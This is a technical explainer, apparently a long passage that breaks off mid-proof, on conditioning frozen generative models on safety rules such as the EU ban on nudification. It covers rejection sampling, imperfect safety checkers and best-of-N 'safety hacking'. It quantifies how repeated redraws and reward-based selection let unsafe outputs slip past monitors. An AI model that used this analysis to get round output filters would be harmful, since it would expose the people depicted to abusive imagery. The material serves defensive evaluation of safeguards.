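# Conditioning a frozen generative model on a safety constraint, and what the hardness of posterior sampling implies

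## What it means to condition a frozen model on safety

A generative model learns a probability distribution over outputs, such as images or text, from examples, and makes new outputs by drawing at random from that distribution. Conditioning the model on a safety requirement means drawing only outputs that meet it, while keeping their relative probabilities unchanged. Conditioning leaves the model's weights, the numbers set during training, as they are, and the extra work happens at inference time, when the model is in use. Statisticians call the general task of drawing from a model's distribution after an observation or constraint has narrowed it posterior sampling. This task is computationally hard in general for the main kinds of modern generative model.

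One example is an image generator already in service when the law changes. Since 2 December 2026, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* gives the maximum fine as €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover. Earlier that year, users of Grok, the AI assistant on the social network X, generated thousands of nude images of people, including minors, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026).

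The ban covers a general-purpose image generator only if the forbidden images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks adequate safeguards "to reliably prevent" them (quoted in Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). Recital 12 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Union act that introduced the ban, lists possible safeguards. Data cleaning and refusal training change the model, while output controls, prompt guardrails at run time, and content classification and filtering do not. Safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such material in each specific case.

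Suppose the provider keeps the weights fixed. Retraining may be too expensive, or the provider may have only the finished model and not its training data. *Composing Normalizing Flows for Inverse Problems* (Whang, Lindgren and Dimakis, 2021) gives both as reasons for reusing a trained model unchanged. Retraining would not give a strict guarantee anyway, at least for text, because fine-tuning a language model never reduces the probability of any text to exactly zero (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024, *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*). So the provider wants to know whether the frozen model can deliver only permitted images and otherwise behave as before, and, if not quite, how much probability remains on forbidden images.

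The base model is the trained model with its weights fixed, and p is its output distribution. The safe set S contains the outputs that meet the safety requirement, and the unsafe set U contains all the others. A single draw from the base model is safe with probability p(S) and unsafe with probability p(U) = 1 − p(S). A sampler's unsafe mass is the total probability it assigns to U. An output has to include any context the requirement depends on. For example, whether an image is lawful can depend on whether the person depicted consented to it, which the pixels don't show, so the output has to include the person's identity and a record of consent.

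### How the base models generate

A normalizing flow draws a list of random numbers z, usually independently from a bell curve, and passes it through an invertible function f to produce x = f(z). *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference* (Papamakarios, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2019) describes f as warping space to mold a simple density into a complicated one. The density falls where f stretches space and rises where f contracts it. Because f is invertible, we can recover z from any output x and compute the exact density of x by dividing the density of z by |det J_f(z)|, the factor by which f scales small volumes near z.

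Designers build f out of simple layers. For example, an additive coupling layer splits its input into two parts, keeps the first unchanged, and adds to the second a quantity that a neural network computes from the first. Subtracting that quantity undoes the layer, however complicated the network is, and the layer preserves volume.

A diffusion model learns to reverse a gradual corruption. *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment* (Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi, 2026) defines the corrupted version of an image X at noise level σ as √(1−σ²)·X + σ·Z, where Z is Gaussian noise. The image is clean at σ = 0 and pure noise at σ = 1. A neural network learns the score, ∇ log p_σ(x), which points in the direction in which the log-density of noisy images rises most steeply. Generation starts from pure noise and uses the score to work back to a clean image in small steps. Moitra and colleagues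 follow the usual theoretical idealization, treating the trained model as an oracle that returns the score at any point and any positive noise level. Flow matching, a closely related method, replaces the random path from noise to image with a deterministic one described by an ordinary differential equation (*Spatially-Grounded Flow Matching*, 2026).

An autoregressive language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, a neural network takes the tokens so far and computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, and the model samples the next token from them, adds it to the text, and repeats. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens gives the exact probability of the whole text.

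Drawing an ordinary sample from any of these models takes little compute, and flows and language models also give the exact probability (or density) of a finished output. But none of these models gives p(S), because it is a sum over every safe output.

### The conditioned distribution

The conditioned distribution gives each output x the probability

p_S(x) = p(x)·1[x∈S] / p(S),

where 1[x∈S] equals 1 if x is in S and 0 otherwise. The numerator deletes the unsafe outputs. Dividing by p(S) rescales what remains, so that the probabilities again add up to one. The formula needs p(S) to be greater than zero.

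A toy image model might have only four outputs: a portrait with probability 0.50, a landscape with 0.30, a still life with 0.15, and a forbidden image with 0.05. Here p(S) = 0.95, and the conditioned distribution gives the three permitted images probabilities of about 0.526, 0.316 and 0.158. The portrait is five thirds as likely as the landscape both before and after conditioning. The same holds for any two safe outputs, because p(S) cancels from the ratio of their probabilities. Kim and colleagues illustrate this with two sentences about where people first cultivated potatoes. If the base model assigns the sentence naming South America 100 times the probability of the one naming Africa, and both meet the constraint, the ratio is still 100 after conditioning. Conditioning therefore preserves what the model has learned about the relative likelihood of permitted outputs, including its errors.

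Two common measures of how far conditioning has moved the model are total variation distance and KL divergence. The total variation distance between distributions q and p is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. The KL divergence KL(q‖p) is the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) when x is drawn from q, where log is the natural logarithm. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q and p are the same.

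Both are easy to compute when there are only two outcomes. Let p give "safe" probability 0.9 and "unsafe" 0.1, and let q give them 0.99 and 0.01. The total variation distance is 0.09. The KL divergence KL(q‖p) is 0.99·log(0.99/0.9) + 0.01·log(0.01/0.1), about 0.071. KL(p‖q) is about 0.144, so the order of the arguments matters. If q instead gives the unsafe outcome probability 0, KL(q‖p) is log(1/0.9), about 0.105, but KL(p‖q) is infinite because p still gives that outcome positive probability. Total variation distance is symmetric and never exceeds 1.

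Among all distributions that give no probability to U, the conditioned distribution is the closest to p in KL(q‖p). Kim and colleagues include a short proof. Let q be any distribution with zero unsafe mass. On the safe set, p(x) = p(S)·p_S(x), simply by rearranging the definition. Substituting this into the divergence gives

KL(q‖p) = average under q of log[ q(x) / (p(S)·p_S(x)) ] = KL(q‖p_S) − log p(S).

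The term −log p(S) does not depend on q, and KL(q‖p_S) is at least zero, reaching zero only when q = p_S. The smallest possible divergence is therefore −log p(S), and only the conditioned distribution p_S attains it. This minimum is about 0.01 if 99% of the base model's outputs are safe, and about 6.9 if one in a thousand is.

Which safe distribution is closest to p depends on how distance is measured. In total variation, the conditioned distribution is only one of many minimizers. Any distribution with no unsafe mass lies at least p(U) away from p, and it attains that minimum as long as it does not reduce the probability of any safe output. In the toy model, we could give the forbidden image's entire 0.05 to the portrait. The resulting distribution would change the odds between portrait and landscape, but its total variation distance from p would still be 0.05, the same as the conditioned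 distribution's. KL divergence is slightly smaller for the conditioned distribution, at about 0.0513 compared with 0.0524.

Moitra and colleagues stress that no distance is canonical here, and they study Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move between outputs to turn one distribution into another. Staying close in this distance means moving each output to a nearby better one, rather than reweighting the existing outputs as with KL divergence. For a safety rule, this would amount to editing an unsafe image into a similar safe one. Such editing may make a sensible product, but it is not conditioning, and it generally changes the odds among the safe outputs.

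Writing down this distribution is easier than sampling from it. Given a language model and a fast checker that decides whether a finished output is safe, we can compute p(x)·1[x∈S] for any text x. Kim and colleagues observe that this does not give us a way to generate texts with the right frequencies. An autoregressive model defines a distribution and lets us sample from it directly, but conditioning the model defines a new distribution without providing a sampler for it. The obvious remedy is to draw from the base model until a safe output appears, which takes 1/p(S) draws on average.

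### Hard and soft conditioning

The conditioned distribution gives unsafe outputs a probability of exactly zero, which is called hard conditioning. Soft conditioning makes unsafe outputs less likely without excluding any. Its standard form is the tilted distribution, proportional to p(x)·exp(r(x)), where r(x) is a reward, or a penalty when negative.

The same form arises from choosing the distribution q that maximizes the average reward minus λ·KL(q‖p), where λ > 0 controls how strongly q is kept close to the base model p. Moitra and colleagues state the standard result that the unique optimum is proportional to p(x)·exp(r(x)/λ), which is the tilted distribution above when λ = 1. Setting the reward to zero on S and minus infinity on U gives the conditioned distribution, so hard conditioning is the limit of soft conditioning as the penalty on U grows.

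With a finite penalty c on every unsafe output, the unsafe mass is

p(U)·e^(−c) / ( p(S) + p(U)·e^(−c) ).

The penalty multiplies the odds of an unsafe output by e^(−c), so the resulting level of safety depends on the original odds. At c = 5, the factor is about 0.0067. If the base model has p(U) = 0.01, the penalty reduces the probability of an unsafe output to roughly 0.00007. If a prompt raises p(U) to 0.9, the same penalty reduces it only to just under 0.06.

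Soft conditioning suits image reconstruction, where the output must match a measurement. Whang and colleagues train a second flow, whose output is the input to the frozen one, to produce images that agree with the visible pixels. Any flow of this kind gives some probability to images that disagree with them, so the KL divergence is infinite under exact conditioning. They therefore smooth the condition with a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the output's measurement and the required one, which is the penalty that Gaussian camera noise would imply.

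An output that narrowly breaks a safety rule can still be harmful, unlike a pixel that is slightly too bright. A penalty that grows with distance from the safe set therefore suits a safety rule only if outputs just outside the set are less dangerous than outputs far from it.

### Observations, safety requirements, and both at once

Work on posterior sampling mostly concerns observations, which are values that the output must match, such as the visible part of a damaged photograph or a required last sentence. An observation is usually a rare event. If a required ending has twenty tokens and each had a one-in-ten chance, the base model would write that ending about once in 10^20 attempts. For a flow or diffusion model with continuous outputs, an exact pixel value has probability zero, so −log p(S) is infinite and the KL characterization does not apply as it stands. The posterior density is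 then the joint density of the visible and hidden pixels divided by the density of the visible ones.

Safety is often a high-probability event. For most requests to an ordinary image generator, nearly every output is lawful, so conditioning on safety removes very little probability. This explains much of the practical difference between reconstructing a photograph and filtering a chatbot, which is easy to miss because both are written as p(x | condition).

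The size of p(S) also depends on the prompt. A prompt is an observation, but a language model can condition on it easily because the prompt comes first and the model continues from it. So p can stand for the model's distribution given a particular prompt, with p(S) varying accordingly. A prompt written to extract forbidden images can make safe outputs rare.

Many applications impose an observation y and a safety requirement together. The target is then proportional to p(x) over the outputs that match y and lie in S. Even when p(U) is small, unsafe outputs can be common among those that match y. The probability that an output is unsafe given y is at most p(U)/p(y), where p(y) is the probability of the observation, and this bound is uninformative once y is as rare as the unsafe outputs. If one output in a thousand is unsafe and one in a million matches y, every output that matches y could be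 unsafe. In nudification, for example, the user supplies a photograph of a clothed person and asks the model to repaint part of it, so the face and the background are fixed in advance. A low rate of unsafe images over all requests is almost no evidence about the rate for this request.

### Feasibility and fidelity

A sampler achieves feasibility if it produces some output in the safe set. It achieves fidelity if it produces safe outputs with the same relative probabilities as the base model. Kim and colleagues note that feasibility is a weak requirement, since a model that always emits the same acceptable text satisfies the constraint.

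The KL identity quantifies the difference. For any sampler q that assigns no probability to unsafe outputs, the divergence from the base model, KL(q‖p), is the sum of −log p(S), which is the same for every such sampler, and KL(q‖p_S), which measures the loss of fidelity. Suppose the toy image model answers every request with the still life. Its divergence from p is then −log 0.15, or about 1.90. Of this, 0.05 is unavoidable because the forbidden image must be excluded, and the remaining 1.85 is distortion.

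How much fidelity matters depends on the use. Under the ban on intimate images, a provider's legal duty concerns only U, so an image generator that returned only blank images would comply, though it would be useless to customers. In scientific imaging, fidelity is nearly the whole purpose, because a doctor or an astronomer wants to know how likely each reconstruction is.

The two goals can also differ in difficulty. A chatbot that may decline to answer always has a safe output available, so feasibility is easy and only fidelity can be hard. But if the output must also match an observation, such as a given final sentence in a text or given pixels in an image, a stock refusal may no longer qualify, and finding even one acceptable output can be very hard.

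### What "hard" means

Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. For an input of length n = 100, an algorithm that takes n² steps needs 10,000, while one that takes 2^n steps needs about 10^30.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which an efficient algorithm can check a proposed proof of a "yes". The standard example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to variables satisfies every clause in a list. Each clause has three parts, such as "a is true, or b is false, or c is true". Every problem in NP translates efficiently into 3-SAT, so a fast algorithm for 3-SAT would solve them all quickly. Hardness proofs for conditioning assume the generally accepted conjecture that no such algorithm exists, written P ≠ NP.

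Sampling is random, so the relevant comparison is with randomized algorithms. RP contains the problems for which some randomized polynomial-time algorithm never answers "yes" wrongly and, when the correct answer is "yes", gives it with probability at least one half. BPP allows errors in both directions, each with probability at most one third. In either class, repeated runs can make the error probability arbitrarily small. Whang and colleagues show that an efficient conditional sampler for flows would imply RP = NP, and Moitra and colleagues call a tilted distribution intractable unless NP ⊆ BPP. Both claims mean that an efficient sampler would give fast randomized algorithms for every problem in NP, including 3-SAT.

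The class #P contains counting problems, such as finding how many assignments satisfy a formula, which is at least as hard as deciding whether any do. Counting matters for conditioning because p(S) is a weighted count. For example, if a model draws all 2^n assignments with equal probability and S contains those that satisfy a formula, then p(S) is the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2^n.

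A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Given only the function's output on a random input, no efficient algorithm has more than a negligible chance of finding an input that produces it. Much of cryptography assumes that such functions exist, and proving that they do would also prove P ≠ NP. If a model draws a random input and prints it together with the function's output, conditioning the model on a given function output means finding an input that produces it.

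A worst-case hardness result rules out any efficient algorithm that succeeds on every input. An efficient algorithm may still succeed on nearly all inputs, since the hard ones may be rare and contrived. Average-case hardness is stronger. It means that efficient algorithms fail on a substantial share of inputs drawn at random from a stated distribution, as they do when inverting a one-way function. A provider with a particular model and rule might hope that the worst case never comes up, but users trying to get past the rule do not choose their prompts at random.

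## Rejection sampling with a safety checker

Rejection sampling draws outputs from the base model one at a time, runs a safety checker on each, and returns the first safe one. Block and Polyanskiy (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, trace the method to a 1951 paper by von Neumann and note that it remains popular. The method works for flows, diffusion models and language models because it uses the base model only as a source of samples.

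Suppose first that the checker never makes a mistake. The accepted outputs then follow the conditioned distribution exactly. For the procedure to return a particular output x in round k, the first k − 1 draws must all be unsafe, and the next draw must be x. The draws are independent, so this has probability

(1 − p(S))^(k−1) · p(x)·1[x∈S].

Summing this over all rounds gives the total probability of returning x. The factors (1 − p(S))^(k−1) form a geometric series with sum 1/p(S), so the total is p(x)·1[x∈S]/p(S), which is p_S(x).

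### The number of draws

Let E be the expected number of draws. The sampler always makes one draw, and with probability 1 − p(S) that draw fails and the sampler starts over. So E = 1 + (1 − p(S))·E, which gives E = 1/p(S). The probability that N draws all fail is (1 − p(S))^N ≤ e^(−N·p(S)), so a limit of log(1/δ)/p(S) draws keeps the probability of failure below δ.

With p(S) = 0.999, the procedure needs 1.001 draws on average, and the first three draws all fail in one request out of a billion. With p(S) = 10⁻⁹, it needs a billion draws on average, and there is a 37% chance that none of the first billion is safe. At one image per second, a billion draws take almost 32 years.

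The average number of draws is also the exponential of −log p(S), the smallest possible KL divergence between a perfectly safe sampler and the base model. It therefore grows exponentially with how far conditioning has to move the model. This makes rejection sampling impractical for most observations, such as the twenty-token ending that the base model writes once in 10^20 attempts. Even ordinary formatting rules can require many draws. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model, for test scripts for the database program SQLite. Only 2 of its 500 scripts obeyed the required grammar. At that rate, a valid script takes 250 draws on average, and 100 draws produce no valid script about two times in three.

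No rule for choosing among the N draws can fail less often than rejection sampling. Rejection sampling fails only when none of the draws is safe, which happens with probability (1 − p(S))^N, and in that case no rule can return a safe one. Block and Polyanskiy prove more generally that von Neumann's rejection sampling is essentially optimal even for targets that reweight outputs by unbounded factors. A faster method has to use something besides finished samples from p, such as the probabilities of partial texts, or samples from a second model trained to produce safe outputs more often.

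### Refusing after N failures

A service can't keep drawing forever, so its provider sets a limit N and returns a refusal if all N draws fail. The user then gets a refusal with probability (1 − p(S))^N and otherwise a sample from p_S. Each round, if reached, has the same probability of returning a given safe output, so stopping early reduces the probabilities of all safe outputs by the same factor and keeps their ratios unchanged. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) prove the corresponding statement for a rejection sampler with a different target in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*.

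The total variation distance between this sampler and p_S is exactly the refusal probability, (1 − p(S))^N. What the procedure does after N failures affects safety but not this distance. Block and Polyanskiy, who study only the distance, let their procedure return one of the rejected draws at random, and here every rejected draw is unsafe. With p(S) = 0.5 and N = 10, both versions are about 0.001 away from p_S in total variation, but the version that refuses never returns an unsafe output, while the version that returns a rejected draw does so with probability about 0.001.

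The refusal rate varies greatly between prompts. With N = 10, a prompt with p(S) = 0.999 is refused once in 10³⁰ requests, one with p(S) = 0.1 about 35% of the time, and one with p(S) = 10⁻⁹ nearly 100% of the time. This is often what a provider wants, since a prompt that makes nearly every output unsafe is usually a request for something forbidden. However, it is a loss for users whose request has a legitimate answer that the base model rarely gives.

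### A checker that makes mistakes

In practice the checker is usually a classifier, a model trained to label outputs as safe or unsafe, and it errs in both directions. Fix a prompt, and let u = p(U) be the base model's unsafe rate on that prompt. Let m be the miss rate, the fraction of unsafe draws that the checker accepts, and let a be the fraction of safe draws that it accepts. A single draw is unsafe and passes the checker with probability um, and it is safe and passes with probability (1 − u)a. The unsafe share of accepted outputs is therefore

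um / ( um + (1 − u)a ).

Suppose a checker accepts 5% of unsafe draws (m = 0.05) and 98% of safe ones (a = 0.98). If the base model is unsafe once in a thousand draws (u = 0.001), the unsafe share after checking is about 5·10⁻⁵, or one in 20,000. If a prompt raises u to 0.999, the same error rates leave an unsafe share of about 98%, because safe outputs are now so rare that the accepted unsafe draws far outnumber them.

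The reason is easier to see in terms of odds. Before checking, the odds of unsafe to safe are u/(1 − u), and the checker multiplies them by m/a, here about 0.051. This has the same effect on the unsafe mass as a soft-conditioning penalty of log(a/m), or about 3, so a provider who filters with an imperfect checker is doing soft conditioning. Half of the accepted outputs are unsafe when u ≈ 0.95.

Errors on safe outputs can reduce fidelity. If the checker accepts output x with probability α(x), the accepted outputs follow the distribution proportional to p(x)·α(x). This preserves the odds among safe outputs only if α is the same for all of them. In the toy image model with portraits at 0.50 and landscapes at 0.30, a checker that wrongly rejects a fifth of the portraits and no landscapes would lower the odds of a portrait over a landscape from 1.67 to 1.33. A checker that rejects only 2% of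 safe images overall could still remove almost all images of one lawful subject, such as medical photographs.

Published error rates vary widely. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) compares several checkers at thresholds that flag at most 5% of safe items, so a is at least 0.95. Its own guard caught 93.2% of harmful responses, so m = 0.068. GLM, the language model with the second-best overall accuracy score on responses, caught only 48.3% at the same limit. With a = 0.95, the guard cuts the odds of an unsafe output to about 7% of their original value, and GLM cuts them only to about 54%. Checkers can accept a much larger share of safe outputs than 95% in everyday use. The classifiers in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) refuse 0.05% of production traffic, compared with 0.38% for their predecessors.

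The miss rate also depends on which unsafe outputs are used to test the checker. A base model with refusal training already declines the most recognizable harmful requests, so a checker that catches those adds little. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) measured a guard on 105 harmful requests that the model did answer. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary conversations, the guard caught 24% of them, for a miss rate of 0.76. Loosening the threshold to 10% false alarms raised the catch rate only to 68%. Two fine-tuned versions caught 88% and 89% at 1% false alarms. The m in the formula has to be measured on the outputs that the base model produces for the prompts in question, because the miss rate on a benchmark can differ greatly.

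A provider might combine several checkers and return only outputs that all of them accept. If the errors were independent, two checkers with m = 0.05 and a = 0.98 would together have m = 0.0025 and a ≈ 0.96. At u = 0.999 this still leaves an unsafe share of 72%, which a third checker would reduce to about 12%. But real errors are far from independent. Iyengar reports in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) that a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems passed at least six of eight language-model judges. Majority voting among judges can even lower the quality of what gets through. This happens whenever voting multiplies wrong acceptances by a larger factor than right ones, as it did with real judges on the mathematics problems but not on a set of science questions. Ball, Gluch and colleagues prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) that,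 under cryptographic assumptions, there are harmful outputs that no efficient filter can recognize.

### Redrawing and blocking

The unsafe share of accepted outputs doesn't depend on how many draws the service allows. The chance that a request ends in an unsafe output does. Let s = um + (1 − u)a be the probability that the checker accepts a single draw. Within N draws, the user receives an unsafe output with probability

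(um/s) · ( 1 − (1 − s)^N ).

Iyengar derives the same formula for the chance of submitting a correct answer, with correct answers replacing unsafe outputs. The probability never exceeds N·um and rises toward um/s as N grows. More draws cannot improve the mix of accepted outputs. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) makes this point about regenerating a program until one passes its tests, when some incorrect programs also pass.

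For the checker with m = 0.05 and a = 0.98, the chance that a request ends in an unsafe output is:

| Base unsafe rate u | One draw, then refuse | Up to 10 draws | Redraw until accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.005% | 0.005% | 0.005% |
| 0.5 | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 0.9 | 4.5% | 25% | 31% |
| 0.999 | 5.0% | 40% | 98% |

On an ordinary prompt the policies are equally safe. On a prompt where unsafe outputs are the norm, redrawing raises the chance of returning one from 5% to near certainty, because each correct rejection gives the checker another chance to miss. Raising the limit N reduces refusals, but if the checker is imperfect, it also makes an unsafe output more likely. Kalai and colleagues find the same trade-off in a sampler that uses agreement among several models instead of a checker. Its probability of an unsafe output is at most R times the average for the safest models, where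 R is the maximum number of rounds, so allowing more rounds reduces refusals but weakens the guarantee.

Blocking after one draw doesn't stop a user from submitting the request again. At u = 0.999, fifty attempts would produce at least one unsafe output with probability 92%. But the provider can now see the repeated attempts and can limit them or suspend the account.

OpenAI's image service blocks images it judges unsafe instead of generating replacements. According to the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a monitor examines each finished image before the user sees it, and other checks screen the prompt and any uploaded images. OpenAI tested the whole system on prompts written to elicit forbidden images, which are not typical of real traffic. With GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, 77.0% of all test prompts led to a safe image, 21.9% to a block and 1.09% to an unsafe image that the system would have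 shown. For prompts about sexual content, the figures were 10.4%, 89.1% and 0.52%.

If we count every block as correct, the system missed 4.7% of unsafe attempts overall and only 0.6% of those involving sexual content. Yet 4.8% of the images shown in the sexual category were unsafe, compared with 1.4% overall, because so few of the sexual attempts were safe. The 4.8% is rough, since the percentages fit a test of as few as 193 sexual prompts with a single unsafe image shown. If every sexual prompt had the same rates and the service redrew until an image passed, 4.8% of these requests would end in an unsafe image, compared with 0.52% when the service blocks instead of redrawing.

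### Choosing the best accepted output

Many services use constrained best-of-N selection instead of returning the first output that passes. They draw N candidates, discard those that the safety checker rejects, and return the one scored highest by a reward model, a second learned model that estimates quality. This deliberately gives up fidelity by favoring high-scoring outputs over typical ones. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) shows that it can also multiply the checker's mistakes. The paper uses "safety hacking" to mean that the procedure returns an unsafe output that passed the checker.

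With a random choice among the accepted candidates, the unsafe share stays at um/(um + (1 − u)a) whatever N is. With a choice by reward, it depends on which accepted outputs get the very highest scores. Pick any score t. Let A(t) be the probability that a single draw is safe, passes the checker and scores above t, and let B(t) be the corresponding probability for an unsafe draw. If no safe accepted candidate scores above t and at least one unsafe accepted candidate does, the procedure must return an unsafe output. So the probability of safety hacking is at least

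(1 − A(t))^N − (1 − A(t) − B(t))^N.

The first term is the chance that no safe accepted candidate exceeds t, and the second removes the cases where no unsafe accepted candidate does either. Suppose no safe output scores above t, and one draw in a hundred is an unsafe output that the checker accepts and that scores above t. The bound is then 63% at N = 100 and 99% at N = 500.

In their main theorem, Wachi and colleagues prove that the probability of safety hacking tends to one as N grows if some threshold t can rise with N so that N·A(t) goes to zero while N·B(t) goes to infinity. This condition means that unsafe accepted outputs have the heavier upper tail, so they far outnumber safe ones at extreme scores. It can hold however rare unsafe accepted outputs are overall.

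In a simple example, the base model produces a safe output with probability 1 − ε and an unsafe one with probability ε. The checker accepts both, and the reward model scores the unsafe output slightly higher. Best-of-N then returns the unsafe output whenever it appears among the candidates, which has probability 1 − (1 − ε)^N. With ε = 0.001, a single draw is unsafe 0.1% of the time, but the best of 3,000 is unsafe 95% of the time. The average errors of the checker and the reward model both shrink to zero as ε does, so even when both are accurate on average, best-of-N usually returns the unsafe output once N reaches a few times 1/ε.

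Wachi and colleagues first simulated the effect. In their toy problem, 39% of draws were safe and accepted, 1% were unsafe but accepted, and the checker rejected the rest. The unsafe outputs were worse on average, but their reward scores had five times as much random error, so a few scored extremely high. The rate of safety hacking rose from 2.3% at N = 1 to 99.96% at N = 8,192. When the unsafe outputs had the same error as the safe ones, the rate fell to zero by N = 32. The danger of a large N therefore depends on the reward model, and a large N improves safety when the model ranks safe outputs highest.

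The effect in real language models was much milder. The researchers drew 256 responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to each of 714 harmful test prompts and filtered them with Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier. A separate classifier from the HarmBench benchmark served as the standard for what was unsafe. With a reward model called Beaver, the unsafe share of returned responses rose from 9.1% at N = 1 to 13.4% at N = 256. With Skywork, another reward model, it fell to 6.8% on the same candidates. Under both reward models, only unsafe candidates had passed the filter in 1.6% of cases, so the gap came from how each model ranked safe responses against unsafe ones. A different safety filter, ShieldGemma, gave a smaller rise with Beaver, from 12.1% to 14.8%. These percentages must partly reflect disagreement between two imperfect classifiers, since HarmBench's labels can also be wrong. This affects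 the comparison between reward models less, because the labels were the same for both.

A provider can limit the amplification by keeping the final choice close to a random choice among accepted outputs. Let κ be the unsafe share under random choice, and let C be the average, under the sampler actually in use, of the factor by which it raises each output's probability over random choice. Wachi and colleagues prove that the sampler's unsafe share differs from κ by at most

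√( (C − 1)·κ·(1 − κ) ),

which doesn't involve N. They also give a sampler that caps C by clipping the reward scores and penalizing concentration on a few outputs. In the toy problem this sampler kept the unsafe share between 1.5% and 2.4% at every N, although the bound for those settings allows almost 34%. It didn't always beat best-of-N, though. With the Skywork reward model at N = 256, its unsafe share was 8.7%, compared with 6.8% for plain best-of-N.

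No choice of C brings the guaranteed upper limit on the unsafe share below κ, because unsafe outputs that passed the checker remain among the candidates. The results also assume that the service draws candidates independently and filters them once. An agent that revises its output in response to the checker's or the reward model's scores could find their mistakes faster, but Wachi and colleagues leave that case open.

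## Why conditioning a normalizing flow is NP-hard

Rejection sampling uses only a model's finished outputs, but a normalizing flow also gives their exact densities and the noise that produced them. Even with this extra information, no efficient algorithm can condition every flow on rare events unless RP = NP, as Lindgren, Whang and Dimakis (2020) proved in *Conditional Sampling from Invertible Generative Models with Applications to Inverse Problems*, an earlier version of their 2021 paper. Their proof turns any 3-SAT formula into a small flow and a single observation, chosen so that a conditioned sample reveals a satisfying assignment if one exists.

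### The flow

The flow takes d + 1 independent random numbers from the standard bell curve: a list x = (x_1, …, x_d) and one more number z. A single additive coupling layer copies x to the output and adds a function of x to z:

y = z + f(x).

The output is the pair (x, y). *NICE* (2014), the paper that introduced this layer, places no restriction on f, so f can encode a formula. Because the layer preserves volume, the density of an output equals the density of its inputs:

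p(x, y) = φ(x_1)·…·φ(x_d)·φ(y − f(x)),

where φ(t) = e^(−t²/2)/√(2π) is the density of the standard bell curve.

Suppose we observe y and want to sample x. The conditioned density of x is proportional to the expression above with y held fixed, so we can compute exactly how much more likely one candidate for x is than another. However, we may have no quick way to find the likely candidates, since f can be close to y in a tiny region and far from it everywhere else.

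### A network that recognizes solutions

We start with a 3-SAT formula with d variables and m clauses (m no longer denotes the checker's miss rate from the previous section). We write true as 1 and false as −1, so an assignment is a list of d signs. The proof needs a network that outputs a large number M at every satisfying assignment and 0 at every point that isn't close to a satisfying assignment. The network is built from ReLU units, which compute ReLU(t) = max(t, 0).

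*Inverting Deep Generative models, One layer at a time* (2019) describes a simpler network for inputs that can only be 1 or −1. For the clause "a or b or c", it uses the unit ReLU(−a − b − c − 2), which outputs 1 when all three variables are false and 0 otherwise. These outputs sum to zero over all clauses exactly when the assignment satisfies the formula. But a flow's inputs can be any real numbers. At x = (0, …, 0) every clause unit outputs 0, so the all-zero input would count as a solution to any formula.

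Lindgren and colleagues avoid this with a tent function δ, which equals 1 at t = 1, falls in a straight line to 0 at distance ε on either side, and is 0 everywhere else. With u = (t − 1)/ε, a few ReLU units produce it exactly:

δ(t) = ReLU(u + 1) − 2·ReLU(u) + ReLU(u − 1).

The width ε is a constant below 1/3, and the examples here use 0.3. The network then has three hidden layers.

- The first layer replaces each x_i with x̃_i = δ(x_i) − δ(−x_i). This is 1 at x_i = 1, −1 at x_i = −1, and 0 when x_i is at least ε away from both.
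- The second layer checks the clauses. Of the eight ways to set three variables, seven satisfy a given clause. For each of these patterns, the network multiplies the three x̃ values by the pattern's signs, averages them, and applies δ to the average. The result is 1 when the variables match the pattern exactly. It is positive only if the average exceeds 1 − ε, which is more than 2/3, and this requires all three variables to have the right sign. At most one pattern can therefore be active, and the sum c_j over the seven patterns of clause j lies between 0 and 1.
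- The third layer outputs f_M(x) = M·ReLU(c_1 + … + c_m − (m − 1)).

If any clause has c_j = 0, the sum is at most m − 1 and the output is 0. At a satisfying assignment, every c_j is 1 and the output is M. We can assume that every variable appears in some clause, so wherever f_M is positive, each x_i is within ε of 1 or −1, and the signs of x give a satisfying assignment.

The network has 6d + 21m + 1 ReLU units, or 9,421 for a formula with d = 100 variables and m = 420 clauses. A computer can construct it almost instantly without determining whether the formula has a solution.

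### Conditioning on y = M

Now set y = z + f_M(x) and condition on y = M. Then either x is near a solution and f_M(x) supplies much of M, or f_M(x) is 0 and z alone equals M. Both are very unlikely, but M is chosen so that the second is far less likely than the first.

When x isn't near a solution, y = z, so the joint density of this case and y = M is at most φ(M), which is proportional to e^(−M²/2).

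For the other case, pick one satisfying assignment and consider the small cube of points x whose coordinates are all within r = ε²/(2m) of it. Each x̃_i is then within r/ε of its value at the solution. The second tent divides by ε again, so each c_j is at least 1 − r/ε² = 1 − 1/(2m). The m clauses together lose at most 1/2, which leaves f_M(x) at M/2 or more. So z has to supply at most M/2, and its density there is at least φ(M/2), proportional to e^(−M²/8). (Lindgren and colleagues give r as 1/(2m), without the factor ε², but correcting this changes only constants.)

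The base model puts each coordinate in the right interval with probability about 0.48r, so x falls in the cube with probability about (0.24·ε²/m)^d. This is e^(−Θ(d log m)), where Θ means "up to a constant factor". The two joint densities are therefore

- away from solutions: at most about e^(−M²/2);
- near solutions: at least about e^(−M²/8 − Θ(d log m)).

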